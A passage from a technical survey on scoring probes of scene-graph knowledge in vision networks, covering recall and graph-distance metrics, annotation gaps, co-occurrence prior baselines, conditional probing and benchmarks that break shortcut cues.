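The K in Recall@K is usually 20, 50 or 100, which is too large for small scenes. Four objects form 12 ordered pairs, so with three kinds of relation there are only 36 possible relations, and Recall@50 would be 100% for any probe that found the objects. Setting K to the number of true relations in each scene avoids this.

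### One number for the whole graph

Graph edit distance is the smallest total weight of the changes that turn the predicted graph into the true one. If every change has weight 1, the distance in the example is 4: recolour D, add left-of(A,B), delete behind(A,D) and add behind(D,A). The distance depends on the weights, and would be 3 if reversing an edge counted as one change.

Finding the smallest set of changes also requires finding the best way to pair the nodes. Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026) say in *3D Scene Graphs* that researchers usually evaluate relations through triplets instead because this search takes so much computation. The computation is less of a problem for a probe on small scenes, and if positions already determine the pairing, the distance can be found by counting the changes.

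The "all facts" score in the table follows Smatch, a measure developed for graphs of sentence meaning. Smatch represents both graphs as lists of facts, pairs their nodes so that as many facts as possible match, and computes F1.

Both measures can conceal a complete failure on relations. A probe that got all eight attributes right but reported no relations would predict 8 of the 12 true facts and nothing false, for an F1 of 0.80. The probe in the example found two relations, yet it has a slightly lower F1 of 0.78 and the same edit distance of 4.

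### Matching by attributes or by relations

The choice of matching can change which errors a study reports. Suppose another probe gets A and C right and reports a red ball that is in the cup and to the right of the cube, and a blue ball that is behind the cube. In the true scene, the two balls' colours are swapped.

| Matching | Attributes right | Relations right | F1, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
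| By attributes | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| By all facts, as in Smatch | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 0.83 |

Matching by attributes gives three relation errors, and matching by all facts gives two colour errors. We can't tell from the graphs alone which description is right. If the probe also predicts positions, we can use them to decide, because they show which ball it placed in the cup.

Using relations to choose the matching also inflates the relation score, just as loss matching favours slots that contain lucky guesses. A study of relations should therefore match objects by position or outline, and use relations only to break ties between otherwise identical objects. It can report Smatch as an additional score.

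### How a missed object spreads

If the probe misses the cup, its relation recall can't exceed 2/4 even if it gets every remaining relation right, so relations also need to be scored with the true objects supplied.

The loss can be large. *COPA-SG* (Lorenz, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) tested three scene-graph models on rendered rooms. The best, DSFormer, had a mean average precision of 67.0 for relations when given the objects' true outlines, and 30.7 when it had to find the objects itself.

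Pair recall, a term used in *RelateAnything* (Neau, 2026), is the share of true relations whose two objects were both found. Relation recall cannot exceed it. On PSG, a collection of photographs with 56 kinds of relation, Neau's model had a Recall@50 of 40.1% with the true boxes and 25.4% with boxes from a detector, whose pair recall was 69.6%. If the model did equally well on the remaining pairs, its expected Recall@50 with the detector's boxes would be 0.696 × 40.1% = 27.9%. Missing objects would then account for about five sixths of the drop in Recall@50, though the objects a detector finds may also be easier to relate.

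Recall also depends on which true pairs are counted in the denominator. *SGR3 Model* (2026) reports relation recall both over all the true pairs and over only those that survived an earlier filtering step. If a filter had discarded the pair A and D in the running example, the second version would give a recall of 2/3 instead of 2/4 for the same predictions.

*OP3DSG* (2026) counts a triplet only if the model retrieves both objects and the relation. It also scores pairs of objects without the relation's label. The difference between the two scores shows how often the model connected the right objects but chose the wrong relation. However, the test for matching an object is lenient, because any overlap in space is enough if the label is also among the top candidates.

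### Incomplete and uneven annotation

Scene-graph researchers rely on recall because people can't label every relation in a photograph. In Visual Genome, the largest hand-annotated collection that Lorenz and colleagues compared, only 3.4% of possible subject-object pairs have a label, and in PSG, 12.6% do.

An unlabelled pair may therefore have a relation that nobody wrote down, and counting predictions for such pairs as errors can make precision meaningless. Neau scored the same predictions in two ways on Haystack, a test set in which people also marked relations as absent. Average precision was 0.035 when every unlabelled pair counted as a false alarm, and 0.56 when only the marked absences did. Recall avoids this problem, but a model can assert any number of false relations without lowering it, as long as the true ones rank high enough.

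Frequent relations dominate recall. In *DSFlash*, Lorenz, Kovganko and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model would reach a Recall@K of 52% on PSG if it got only the most frequent 5% of relation types right, which is about three types. They therefore report mean recall.

They also warn that some earlier models output several relations for the same true pair of objects, which gave them more attempts than the definition of mean recall allows. The usual remedy, graph-constrained scoring, counts only the highest-scoring relation for each pair. For Neau's model, dropping this rule changed Recall@50 by 11.6 points on VG150, a benchmark with the 50 most frequent relations of Visual Genome, and by 19.0 points on PSG. The rule is poorly suited to targets where several relations can hold for one pair.

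### Three priors that recall rewards

Neau's paper introduces a relation model, RelateAnything, and a benchmark, OV-SGG-Bench. It also analyzes existing metrics and identifies three kinds of prior knowledge that raise a model's recall without improving how well the model interprets the image.

**Shared triplets.** A model benefits if its training data contains the same combinations as the test, such as "person on horse". Neau measures this overlap as the share of training relations whose combination of subject class, relation and object class also appears in the benchmark. For VG150, the overlap was 90.9% for the data used to fine-tune OvSGTR, an earlier model, and 12.8% for RelateAnything's data. A version of RelateAnything trained on more Visual Genome data reached a Recall@50 of 54.3% on VG150, the best result Neau knows of for a model not trained on the benchmark itself. But it was the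 worst of Neau's models on every measure for rare relations.

Testing on data from the same source as the training data similarly exaggerates progress. Doubling the training images raised recall by 15% on held-out images from the same collection, but by only 2.5% to 3.8% on two other benchmarks.

The next section covers a table that returns the most frequent relation for two object classes. It labelled 50.9% of PSG's relations correctly, against 43.3% for RelateAnything. Averaged over kinds of relation, the scores were 20.7% for the table and 31.6% for RelateAnything. The table was given the true object classes, which RelateAnything never receives, so the comparison shows how little ordinary recall depends on the image, not that the model is weak.

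**Annotation habits.** Models can learn which pairs of objects people tend to label. On PSG, 78% of the relations that one version of RelateAnything reported were for pairs without any label, and 11% matched a labelled triplet. The model's score for how likely a pair is to have a label improved recall on ordinary benchmarks but made the model worse on SpatialSense, where people judged whether statements were true or false.

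Lorenz and colleagues found an especially simple habit of this kind in PSG's annotation files, where a relation from an earlier object to a later one was three times as likely to have a label as the reverse. Their model quickly learned to exploit this when it was given each pair of objects in file order. A probe could do the same, so the order of the objects within each pair needs to be random.

### Two scoring conventions

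Neau also found that two rules of scoring can matter more than the differences between published models.

The standard matching rule for detected objects credits a triplet if its labels are right and both predicted boxes overlap the true ones sufficiently, even if several predicted boxes cover the same object. On VG150, an average of three boxes covered each object that the detector found, so about nine pairs of boxes could match a relation between two such objects. Requiring a one-to-one match lowered OvSGTR's Recall@50 by 2.45 points, about as much as the 2.39 points it had gained from a larger image network.

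The other convention is how many boxes the detector keeps. Changing only its confidence threshold and maximum number of boxes moved the ceiling on VG150 by 19 points, while all the published methods on the leaderboard were within 4.3 points of each other. One detector appeared better than another, with a ceiling of 0.82 against 0.64, because it kept 97 boxes per image and the other kept 27. With equal numbers of boxes, the second detector reached 0.83. In a set-valued probe, the number of outputs and the threshold for "no object" have the same effect as these detector settings, so a study should report both.

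Models that answer in free text, unlike probes with a fixed list of relations, also need a rule for deciding when two phrases mean the same thing. On PSG, the text model ROBIN-3B had a higher mean recall than RelateAnything under exact matching (20.0% against 13.0%), but a lower one when synonyms were accepted (25.1% against 31.3%). Judging synonyms by the similarity of their text vectors is risky for relations, since "above" and "below" had a cosine similarity of 0.95 in one text encoder that Neau tested.

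### The six measures of OV-SGG-Bench

OV-SGG-Bench reports six measures because each one has a shortcut that the others can expose. Where a measure covers several datasets, the table gives the result for PSG:

| What it tests | Measure | Best earlier model | RelateAnything | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new datasets | F1@50 | 27.9 | 34.7 | similar training labels |
| Precision on marked absences | average precision | 52.1 | 72.6 | ranking well without ever asserting a relation |
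| Answers from 19,103 phrases | mean Recall@50 | 25.1 | 28.3 | frequent words such as "on" |
| Detected objects | mean Recall@50 | 6.2 | 20.5 | none, but the detector limits the score |
| Information in the graph | bits per image | 13.4 | 18.6 | satisfying the model that acts as judge |
| Spatial statements | area under the curve | 59.1 | 69.0 | positions of the boxes alone |

F1@50 is the harmonic mean of Recall@50 and mean Recall@50. Unlike the usual F1 score, it doesn't include precision, so false relations don't lower it directly. The area under the curve is the percentage chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one.

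For the information score, a vision-language model judges whether each reported relation is true. Each accepted relation scores −log₂ p bits, where p is the relation's frequency in PSG's training labels, so "on" scores 2.31 bits and "riding" scores 7.04. With ten pairs per image from each model, the judge accepted slightly more relations from OvSGTR than from RelateAnything (4.33 against 4.07), but RelateAnything's accepted relations averaged more bits (4.57 against 3.09).

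When the same judge saw whole graphs at their normal length, it preferred OvSGTR's in 49 of 58 clear decisions, but when both graphs had ten pairs, it preferred RelateAnything's in 40 of 64. Neau chose the information score because it doesn't depend on a graph's length and because a judge that sees one relation at a time can't detect repetition. These are reasonable grounds, but Neau designed both the benchmark and the model that leads on it. Users who can't tolerate false relations would weigh the results differently, and Neau recommends a shorter graph for them.

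The need for caution is clearest on the spatial test, where a baseline given only the box positions judges 68.8% of the statements correctly, compared with 62.5% for RelateAnything and 59.0% for OvSGTR. Neau therefore does not treat RelateAnything's 69.0 as evidence of visual spatial reasoning.

Neau rescales five of the measures and combines them with a harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. RelateAnything scores 40.1 and OvSGTR 11.8. Neau leaves out the measure with 19,103 phrases because its result depends too much on the rule for synonyms.

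### Auditing missing relations

People can also check the relations that a model reports for unlabelled pairs. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *RelWitness*, propose such an audit for scans of rooms:

1. Pool the predictions of all the models under comparison, and sample them evenly by kind of relation, frequency and confidence.
2. Show annotators the pictures, the depth data, the outlines of the two objects and the evidence that the model used, but not which model made the prediction.
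3. Have them label each relation as supported, unsupported, ambiguous or not observable.
4. Accept a missing relation if at least two annotators call it supported.

The audit then measures what share of the accepted missing relations each model found, what share of its unlabelled predictions are supported, and what share of its confident predictions are unsupported. It also counts duplicates, such as "on" and "supported by" for the same contact.

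All the results in the paper are simulated placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the audit works. The design also has two weaknesses. Showing annotators the model's evidence may incline them to agree with it. The recall figure covers only relations that at least one model predicted, so it leaves out any relation that every model missed.

A probing study could do this on a smaller scale by having two people judge a few hundred of the probe's unlabelled predictions without seeing its evidence. That would be enough for a rough estimate of the probe's precision.

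### A differentiable distance between graphs

Ordinary training losses treat every wrong label alike and score each object and pair separately. Graph edit distance compares whole graphs, but its search for a matching between them is hard to combine with gradient-based training. *A Differentiable 3D Scene Graph Metric via Contextual Hellinger Triplet Geometry* (Jun, Choi and Kang, 2026) avoids the search by assuming that the predicted and true graphs have the same objects in the same places.

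Their distance works as follows:

1. Describe every object class by a distribution over contexts, which includes a marker for the class itself and the relations in which it occurs in the training graphs. Do the same for every relation. "No relation" has only its own marker.
2. For an object with uncertain class, mix the distributions in proportion to the predicted probabilities. Treat uncertain relations in the same way.
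3. Compare two distributions P and Q with s(P, Q) = Σ √(P(ω)Q(ω)), summing over all contexts ω. The result is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.
4. For each ordered pair of objects, multiply the similarities of the predicted and true subject, relation and object. The alignment term is the average of 1 minus this product.
5. Within each graph, compute the same kind of product between every two triplets. The geometry term is the average squared difference between the values for the predicted graph and those for the true graph.
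6. Add the two terms and take the square root.

If each combination of colour and class in the running example counts as one label, and different labels have a similarity of 0, the wrong colour of D removes all credit from the six ordered pairs that include D. The missing left-of(A,B) removes the credit from one more pair, so the alignment term is 7/12, or 0.58. If "green ball" and "red ball" have a similarity of 0.8 instead, the four pairs that link D with B or C regain most of their credit, and the term falls to 0.32. The two pairs that link D with A still get no credit because their relations are wrong.

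Jun and colleagues prove that this distance is a metric. It is zero only for identical graphs, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two graphs is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The proof requires a fixed pairing of the objects and a distinct marker for each label.

They trained a scene-graph model with the squared distance in place of the usual losses, then gave its graphs to a program that generates 3D rooms. The rooms were closer to those made from the true graphs. FID, which measures the difference between sets of images, fell from 54.62 to 49.93. The alignment term alone gave 51.68 and the geometry term alone 52.84. In a study with 32 people, 61.5% of the judgements rated the new model's object relations more plausible, 21.7% favoured the old model's, and the rest were ties.

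These results support using the distance as a training loss, but they don't show whether it ranks imperfect graphs as people would, which a score needs to do. Using it for probing also requires matching a set-valued probe's objects to those in the reference graph, and the researchers leave partly matched graphs to future work. The distance also treats labels with similar contexts as similar, so it only slightly penalizes a probe for confusing two objects that usually stand on tables. This suits room generation, but in probing we often need to know whether the network distinguishes exactly such objects.

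### What a simulator solves

A simulator can label every relation that its rules define. When it does, any of those relations without a label is truly absent, so precision, F1 and average precision are all meaningful. A probe can't learn annotators' habits from these labels, and the labels don't need an audit.

The rules also remove disagreements between annotators about words such as "behind". The CoPA-SG dataset stores an angle or a distance with most relations. For comparisons with older models, Lorenz and colleagues count a direction as true up to 10° and false above 20°, and leave out those in between. They can also score the angle itself. Their best model for predicting angles was wrong by 15.0° on average.

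Recall@K works badly when every relation in an image is labeled. CoPA-SG has about 2,400 relations per image, and several can hold for the same pair of objects. Even a perfect model would have a mean Recall@50 of only 0.077, so CoPA-SG uses average precision for each relation instead.

Other problems remain. Some relations are far more common than others, a missed object removes its relations, and duplicate predictions need a one-to-one match. If a generator always puts cups on tables, object classes still predict relations. Training and test scenes from the same generator also share most of their triplets. Complete labels can add a problem, because thousands of left-of relations that follow from a few positions can far outnumber the relations that don't follow from positions. The experimenter can change the generator's settings, which is an advantage over collecting photographs.

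### A minimum set of scores

A probing study should report at least the following:

- **Objects:** precision and recall, with the matching rule, the distance limit, the number of outputs and the threshold for "no object".
- **Attributes and positions:** accuracy for each attribute, the share of objects with every attribute right, and the position error of matched objects.
- **Relations between true objects:** precision, recall and F1 for each kind of relation, and their average over kinds, with direction counted.
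- **Relations between predicted objects:** the same scores, along with pair recall, which shows how many relations the probe could have found.
- **The whole graph:** F1 over all facts, if readers need a single number, but never without the separate relation scores.
- **If labels are incomplete:** Recall@K and mean Recall@K in place of precision and F1 for relations, with the value of K and whether each pair gets one guess or several. A sample of predictions that people have judged true or false should accompany them.

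## How much of a probe's score could have been guessed

If a probe predicts in(B,C) for the running example, it may have decoded the relation from the network's activations, or it may have decoded only "ball" and "cup" and learned from its training labels that balls are usually in cups. Every score in the previous section counts the prediction the same way in both cases. Control tasks and untrained networks measure how much a probe learns by itself, but not how much of its score follows from the object labels. Measuring that requires a baseline that predicts relations from the object labels alone.

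### Building the co-occurrence prior

The co-occurrence prior is a table of relation frequencies for every ordered pair of object labels. An experimenter can build it from the training scenes as follows:

1. For each ordered pair of labels s and o, count how often the pair occurs, n(s, o), and how often each relation r links it, n(s, r, o). "No relation" counts as a relation.
2. Smooth the counts with p(r | s, o) = (n(s, r, o) + k p(r)) / (n(s, o) + k). Here p(r) is the relation's frequency over all pairs, and k is a number such as 10.
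3. For each pair in a test scene, predict the relation with the highest probability.

Suppose the training scenes contain 100 pairs of a ball and a cup, of which 60 are "in", 20 are "left-of" and 20 have no relation. The prior then predicts "in" for every ball and cup. Smoothing matters for rare pairs. If a cup and a lamp occur together only twice, both times with the cup on the left, the raw counts give "left-of" a probability of 1. If 20% of all pairs are "left-of" and 60% have no relation, smoothing with k = 10 lowers "left-of" to 4/12 and raises "no relation" to 6/12, so the prior predicts "no relation" instead. Smoothing also prevents probabilities of zero, which would make the loss infinite if an unseen combination appeared. The best k is the one with the lowest loss on held-out scenes. If several relations can hold for one pair, each relation needs its own yes/no frequency.

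A probing study needs two versions of this baseline. The first looks up the true labels and is the comparison for the probe's score on relations between true objects. The second looks up the labels the probe decodes and is the comparison for its score on predicted objects. If the probe mistakes the cup for a bowl, the second version looks up "ball" and "bowl", so it makes the same recognition errors as the probe. The probe's lead over this version shows how much its relation part adds to its own object labels.

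### The table that beat the models

*Neural Motifs* made this baseline well known. In Visual Genome, guessing the most frequent relation for a pair of object labels is correct for 70% of annotated relations, and the five most frequent include the correct one 97% of the time. Knowing the relation, however, reveals little about the objects.

The paper compared the table with scene-graph models in three settings. The results are Recall@50 in per cent, except for the last column, which averages Recall@50 and Recall@100 over all three settings:

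| Model | True boxes and labels | True boxes only | Neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model, rebuilt with the same detector | 59.3 | 34.6 | 20.7 | 39.3 |
| Frequency table | 59.9 | 32.4 | 23.5 | 40.2 |
| Frequency table, overlapping boxes only | 60.6 | 32.3 | 26.2 | 40.7 |
| MotifNet without context | 63.7 | 34.8 | 26.2 | 42.4 |
| MotifNet | 65.2 | 35.8 | 27.2 | 43.6 |

The table beat the best earlier model on average, but not when the models had to label the objects in the true boxes. The table's recall fell from 59.9% to 32.4% when it had to use predicted labels, so the two versions of the baseline aren't interchangeable. Restricting the table to overlapping boxes helped because most annotated relations link objects whose boxes overlap. A perfect classifier with this restriction would still reach a recall of 91%.

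MotifNet, the paper's own model, contains the prior, because its score for a relation includes a learned number for that relation and pair of labels. Comparing the restricted table with MotifNet without context is therefore a better way to measure the contribution of visual information. MotifNet without context is 1.7 points ahead on average.

Later work treated the strength of this baseline as a fault in the data. Yang, Russakovsky and Deng (2019), in *SpatialSense*, found that 66% of the spatial relations in Visual Genome are "on", as are 89.37% of the relations that involve a table. They collected a dataset on which such guesses were meant to fail. Annotators had to keep trying until they stated a true or false relation that a program misjudged. The program averaged the outputs of two models, one given only the object names and the relation, and the other given the relation and the positions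 where the annotator had clicked. The dataset contains 17,498 statements about 11,569 images, with equal numbers true and false for each of nine relations. The best relation models of the time did about as well on it as simple baselines.

The problem has not gone away, since the table also labelled more relations correctly than RelateAnything in Neau's 2026 comparison on PSG.

### What the prior leaves, in bits

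Accuracy is a poor measure of what a probe adds to a strong prior. Suppose cups are on tables 90% of the time and under them 10% of the time. The prior always predicts "on" and is right 90% of the time. The uncertainty it leaves is:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

A probe with an accuracy of 92% and a loss of 0.35 bits is only two percentage points more accurate than the baseline, but it removes 0.12 bits of uncertainty, a quarter of what remains under the baseline.

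A probe can also have high accuracy but a poor loss. If it is right 92% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, its loss is about 0.80 bits, which is worse than the prior's. The probe has information about the relation but is far too confident. Rescaling its scores on held-out scenes, so that its probabilities match how often it is right, would give a fairer estimate.

Subtracting the probe's loss from the prior's can still understate what the activations add, because the probe may have trouble reading the labels. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline information to the probe. If B is the baseline, φ is the activations and Perf is a probe's performance, the two methods compute:

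ordinary comparison: Perf(φ) − Perf(B)

conditional probing: Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets join the two vectors, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces the activations. If performance is the negative loss, the second difference estimates how many bits the activations add to the baseline for a probe of the chosen kind.

In an extreme example, half of the pairs in a dataset are a cup and a table, and the cup is always on the table. The other half are a ball and a box, and the ball is in the box as often as it is behind it. The network stores a single number. For a ball and a box, the number is 1 for "in" and 0 for "behind", but for a cup and a table it is 0 or 1 at random.

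| Information available | Uncertainty about the relation |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 bits |
| Labels | 0.5 bits |
| The network's number | 1.0 bits |
| Both | 0 bits |

The ordinary comparison gives 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 bits, so the network appears to contain less information about the relation than the labels do. Conditional probing gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits, because the stored number contains exactly the information missing from the labels.

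Hewitt and colleagues probed ELMo for parts of speech, using word vectors without context as B. The ordinary comparison gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, whereas conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore a loss of information that the word itself already supplied. The language model RoBERTa showed the same effect over more layers, but conditioning did not change the trends for names and sentiment. Similarly, a late layer in a vision network could seem to lose information about relations when only the object labels have become harder to read.

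When B is a pair of labels, it should have one entry for each ordered pair. If it has separate entries for the subject and the object, a linear probe can only add their effects and may not reproduce the frequency table, so part of what the activations seem to add would come from the prior. B should also contain the true labels, because with decoded labels the activations can seem to add information about the relation when they only correct a recognition error.

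Even with the true labels, the gain may not come from the relation itself. The activations may also reveal that a cup is large or a table is made of glass, and these attributes can make one relation more likely. Adding the attributes to B removes their contribution to the gain.

### Matching raises the level of chance

Object scores need a baseline too. Loss matching raises the score of a constant answer, just as it did for the coin-tossing head in the section on slots. Suppose every scene has two objects, each independently red or blue with equal probability, and a probe ignores the activations and always outputs one red and one blue object. After matching, both outputs are right in the half of scenes where the true colours differ, and one is right in the rest. The probe therefore averages 75%, while always answering "red" for both objects would average 50%.

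The baseline depends on the other details of the probe:

- **Spare outputs.** With four outputs, two red and two blue, and no penalty for leftovers, the constant answer is right about both objects in every scene.
- **More attributes.** If each object is a red cube, red ball, blue cube or blue ball with equal probability, always answering "red cube and blue ball" gets 44% of whole records right, compared with 25% without matching.
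- **Sorting.** If the answer key lists blue objects before red ones, always answering "blue, red" is again right 75% of the time. The first object is blue unless both are red, and the second is red unless both are blue.

Dittadi and colleagues accounted for this when comparing slots with flat vectors. Their baseline was the best constant output, and they explain in a footnote that a varied set of uninformed guesses may be enough for the matching algorithm to find suitable objects. For flat vectors, they found this output by gradient descent from ten random starts. For slots, one head processes every slot, so a constant head gives the same record each time and gains nothing from matching. In the two-colour example, the baseline would be 75% for a flat vector and 50% for slots. If both scored 80%, the flat vector would therefore beat its baseline by 5 percentage points and the slots by 30.

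The baseline is hard to calculate by hand when there are many objects and attributes. One can instead measure it by shuffling the activations among the scenes and training the same probe on the shuffled data, with the same loss, number of outputs and matching rule. The test score of this retrained probe is the score it can get without information about the scene.

### Readers of the input

Good guesses can come from the positions and sizes of the two boxes as well as from labels. A predictor that receives these measurements can get "left-of" right almost every time, and it can often guess "in" when one box is inside the other. We call it an input-only reader because it receives simple measurements of the picture but none of the network's activations. In OV-SGG-Bench, a predictor using box positions alone judged spatial statements better than the relation models did.

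*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. It contains rendered scenes, each with four to eight simple objects on flat ground, and statements about five relations: closer, taller, touching, between, and whether an object fits through a gap. Each relation has a cue measurable in the picture. For "fits", the cue is whether the gap is at least as many pixels wide as the object. In one scene, a cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, so the cube looks too wide. But the cube is nearer the camera, and on the ground it is 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85, so it fits.

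The cue is right for exactly half of the statements about each relation, so a model that uses only the cue scores 50%. The shortcut gap is the accuracy when the cue is right minus the accuracy when it is wrong. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were right on about 76% to 86% of the statements, with shortcut gaps of 18 to 37 percentage points. At medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right on 96.0% of statements where the cue was right and 61.0% where it was wrong. All three models reached 99% to 100% when they received the ground coordinates and exact definitions instead of the picture. The models could therefore apply the definitions, and their errors came from working out the layout incorrectly and from reading words such as "between" more loosely than the definitions do.

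Dan also trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-4B, using the average of the image tokens inside each object's true outline. For comparison, the same kind of probe received exact pixel measurements of the object. These are the results for an object's depth in the scene:

| Input | R² for depth |
|---|---|
| Layer 16 of the language part | 0.93 |
| Image tokens entering the language part | 0.86 |
| Pixel measurements, linear reader | 0.87 |
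| Pixel measurements of all objects, decision trees | 0.95 |

Layer 16 beat the linear reader but not the decision trees, which can combine the measurements nonlinearly. The network has probably put the depth into a form that a linear map can read, without adding information beyond the picture's measurements. However, the network had to extract this information from pixels, whereas the readers received exact measurements. Its activations also generalized better than the linear reader when Dan trained the probes on the easier scenes and tested them on the hard ones, with an R² of 0.79 compared with 0.66.

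The input-only reader was most informative for the model's answers. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether each statement was true. On the statements with a misleading cue, excluding those with "closer", the probe was right 65.8% of the time and the model's own answers were right 51.0% of the time. Decision trees that received only the pixel measurements and the form of the statement were right 65.2% of the time. A trained probe could therefore have learned to compute the answer from such measurements, so its higher score doesn't establish that the model had computed the correct answer but failed to give it.

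### Blanking the picture

Removing the picture tests whether an answer depends on it at all. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, then repeated the questions with a plain grey image. They also trained linear probes on the activations at the point where the model answers. These are percentages, and the model's answers are averaged over the two possible directions so that a constant answer scores 50:

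| Direction | Probe | Probe, shuffled labels | Answers, real image | Answers, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 57 | 82.6 | 50.7 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 63 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 55 | 31.6 | 46.3 |

The picture made no difference to the model's answers for the direction with the best probe. Substituting a real picture from another question also changed little (68.6%). Amplifying the signal for "above" and "below" in the activations raised the model's unaveraged accuracy by 21 points with the picture and 19 without it, so even a successful intervention may act on the model's guess. For "in front" and "behind", the model did worse with the picture than without it, which suggests that it interpreted a real visual cue backwards.

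Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe for "above" and "below" reads a default towards "above". But a default that is the same for every question can't explain an accuracy of 94.1%. The probe must have used something that varies between questions, which could be the picture or the names of the objects. The names do help somewhat, because the model scored 70.3% without the picture, while a constant answer would have scored 50%. Training and testing the same probe on activations from the grey images would test this directly, because whatever accuracy remains can't come from the picture.

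A simple text classifier can help show whether a probe's score could have been guessed from the wording of the input. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) studied models that confidently answer questions about an image they have not received. Linear probes could detect this behaviour in the activations, but a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from the individual words of a question, could not detect it. The probes are therefore unlikely to have relied on particular words, but they could still have used more complicated clues in the text, because the classifier ignores word order.

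### Moving a worker away from an excavator

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* tests whether two vision-language models respond to where objects are or only to which objects are present. The task was to judge whether a worker on a building site was close enough to an excavator to be in danger of being struck. The two pictures in each of the 355 pairs show the same scene and the same cut-out worker, near the excavator in one and far from it in the other. A third version of each scene has no worker. A prior based on labels gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair.

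| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "Hazard" answers, worker near | 85% | 100% |
| "Hazard" answers, worker far | 76% | 100% |
| "Hazard" answers, no worker | 11% | 100% |
| Rise in hazard score from adding a distant worker | 1.48 | 3.26 |
| Further rise from moving the worker close | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Near or far, from the model's hazard score (AUROC) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Near or far, from a probe (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.91 |

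The hazard score is the model's preference for "hazard" over "safe" on a logarithmic scale. AUROC is the chance that a near picture scores higher than a far one, so guessing gives 0.5. The worker's presence raised the hazard score 2.4 times as much as the worker's position did in one model, and 3.2 times as much in the other. The activations still contained the position. Splitting the data by pairs kept the probes from succeeding by recognising scenes.

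The explanation in the title fits Qwen better than InternVL. Qwen usually answered "safe" until a worker appeared. InternVL answered "hazard" even without a worker, so the excavator and a question about danger were enough to produce its error without two objects occurring together.

The probe scores also need an input-only baseline. The editing program placed many of the distant workers as far from the excavator as the scene allowed, which probably put them near the edge of the picture. A classifier given only the worker's coordinates would show how much of the 0.82 and 0.91 this placement explains. Qwen's relation probe may have relied on the worker's position in the picture, since its AUROC fell to 0.52 on 140 unedited photographs, half of them with a worker in the danger zone. The object probes still worked on these photographs, detecting the worker in 96.4% of them and the excavator in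 all of them. The photographs also had several workers, varied viewpoints and labels based on human judgement, so reliance on position is only one possible reason for the drop.

The same photographs show how a test set can hide reliance on co-occurrence. Every photograph contained both a worker and an excavator. Qwen detected 93% of the violations but recognised only 11% of the safe scenes as safe. If most of the safe photographs had lacked a worker or an excavator, the model could have scored well by checking whether both were present.

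### Test data that make guessing fail

**Balanced pairs.** In a simulator, the experimenter can choose the relation independently of the labels, so that each pair of labels occurs equally often with each relation. The frequency table then does no better than chance. Positions and sizes need balancing too, as in *CueClash*, but this can introduce new differences. In *CueClash*, a third object hides the point of contact in every touching pair for which the cue is wrong, and the false "between" statements with a misleading cue are all close to the threshold. Dan therefore also reports the gap without "touching" and "between", which is 7–29 points across all difficulty levels instead of 18–37.

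Balancing one cue also leaves others in place. For "between", *CueClash* balances a cue based on the centres of the objects' visible areas. But a simple reader that uses each object's lowest visible point correctly judges 98% of the easy statements that the balanced cue gets wrong. Experimenters should therefore train several input-only readers on the finished dataset and check that all of them fail.

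When a label pair is held out, so that no training scene contains both a cup and a table, for example, the probe can't memorise their usual relation. It can still learn which relations cups and tables each tend to have. In Visual Genome, "on" would be a good guess for almost anything paired with a table. The baseline for this test therefore combines the relation frequencies for the subject alone and the object alone.

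**Counterfactual scenes** change only the relation, just as the swapped-pair tests for binding change only which object has an attribute. The experimenter moves the ball from inside the cup to behind it and scores the two scenes as a pair. A third version without the ball, like the building sites without a worker, separates the effect of the ball's presence from that of its position.

**Relations that the prior gets wrong.** An experimenter can test a probe on existing data by selecting the relations that the frequency table gets wrong. In the example with cups and tables, a probe with 92% accuracy might be right about 97% of the cups on tables and 47% of those under them. Another probe with the same accuracy might be right about 100% and 20%, and would have learned little beyond the prior. The experimenter needs both figures, because a probe that always answers "under" would be right about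 every selected case.

A high overall score can hide frequent errors on the cases where a simple guess fails. Dan used a test from CV-Bench in which a model must say which of two objects in a photograph is closer to a third in the real scene. Always choosing the object that is closer in the image gives the right answer 80.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right about 90.3% of the photographs, but it chose the object closer in the image in 48% of those where that answer was wrong.

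### When the prior belongs in the answer

It would be wrong to count every sign of the prior as a failure, because a network that has learned how often cups are on tables has learned something true about the world. In *CueClash*, the cues for "taller", "touching", "between" and "fits" agreed with the truth for 82% to 99% of the possible statements under random placement, and Dan accepts that a model would be sensible to rely on them in ordinary pictures.

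Using the prior can also be the best way to interpret an unclear picture. Suppose a chair hides most of a cup, and what remains visible is four times as likely if the cup is under the table as if it is on top. The prior favours "on" by nine to one. Combining the two gives odds of nine to four for "on", a probability of 69%. An observer who answers "on" will be wrong in a test of unusual scenes, but right more often than not in the scenes it normally has to judge. A low score on unusual scenes is therefore stronger evidence of a fault when the relation is clearly visible.

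In a probing study, it matters whether the prior is in the network or only in the probe. A probe trained on ordinary scenes learns the prior from its labels, even if the network doesn't contain it. Training the probe on balanced scenes prevents this. The experimenter can then test it on pictures in which the relation is hard to see. If the probe still tends to predict "on" for cups and tables and "in" for balls and cups, the tendency probably comes from the activations, because it was absent from the training labels. If the probe shows no such tendency, the network may still contain the prior, since the probe may have learned to cancel it during training.
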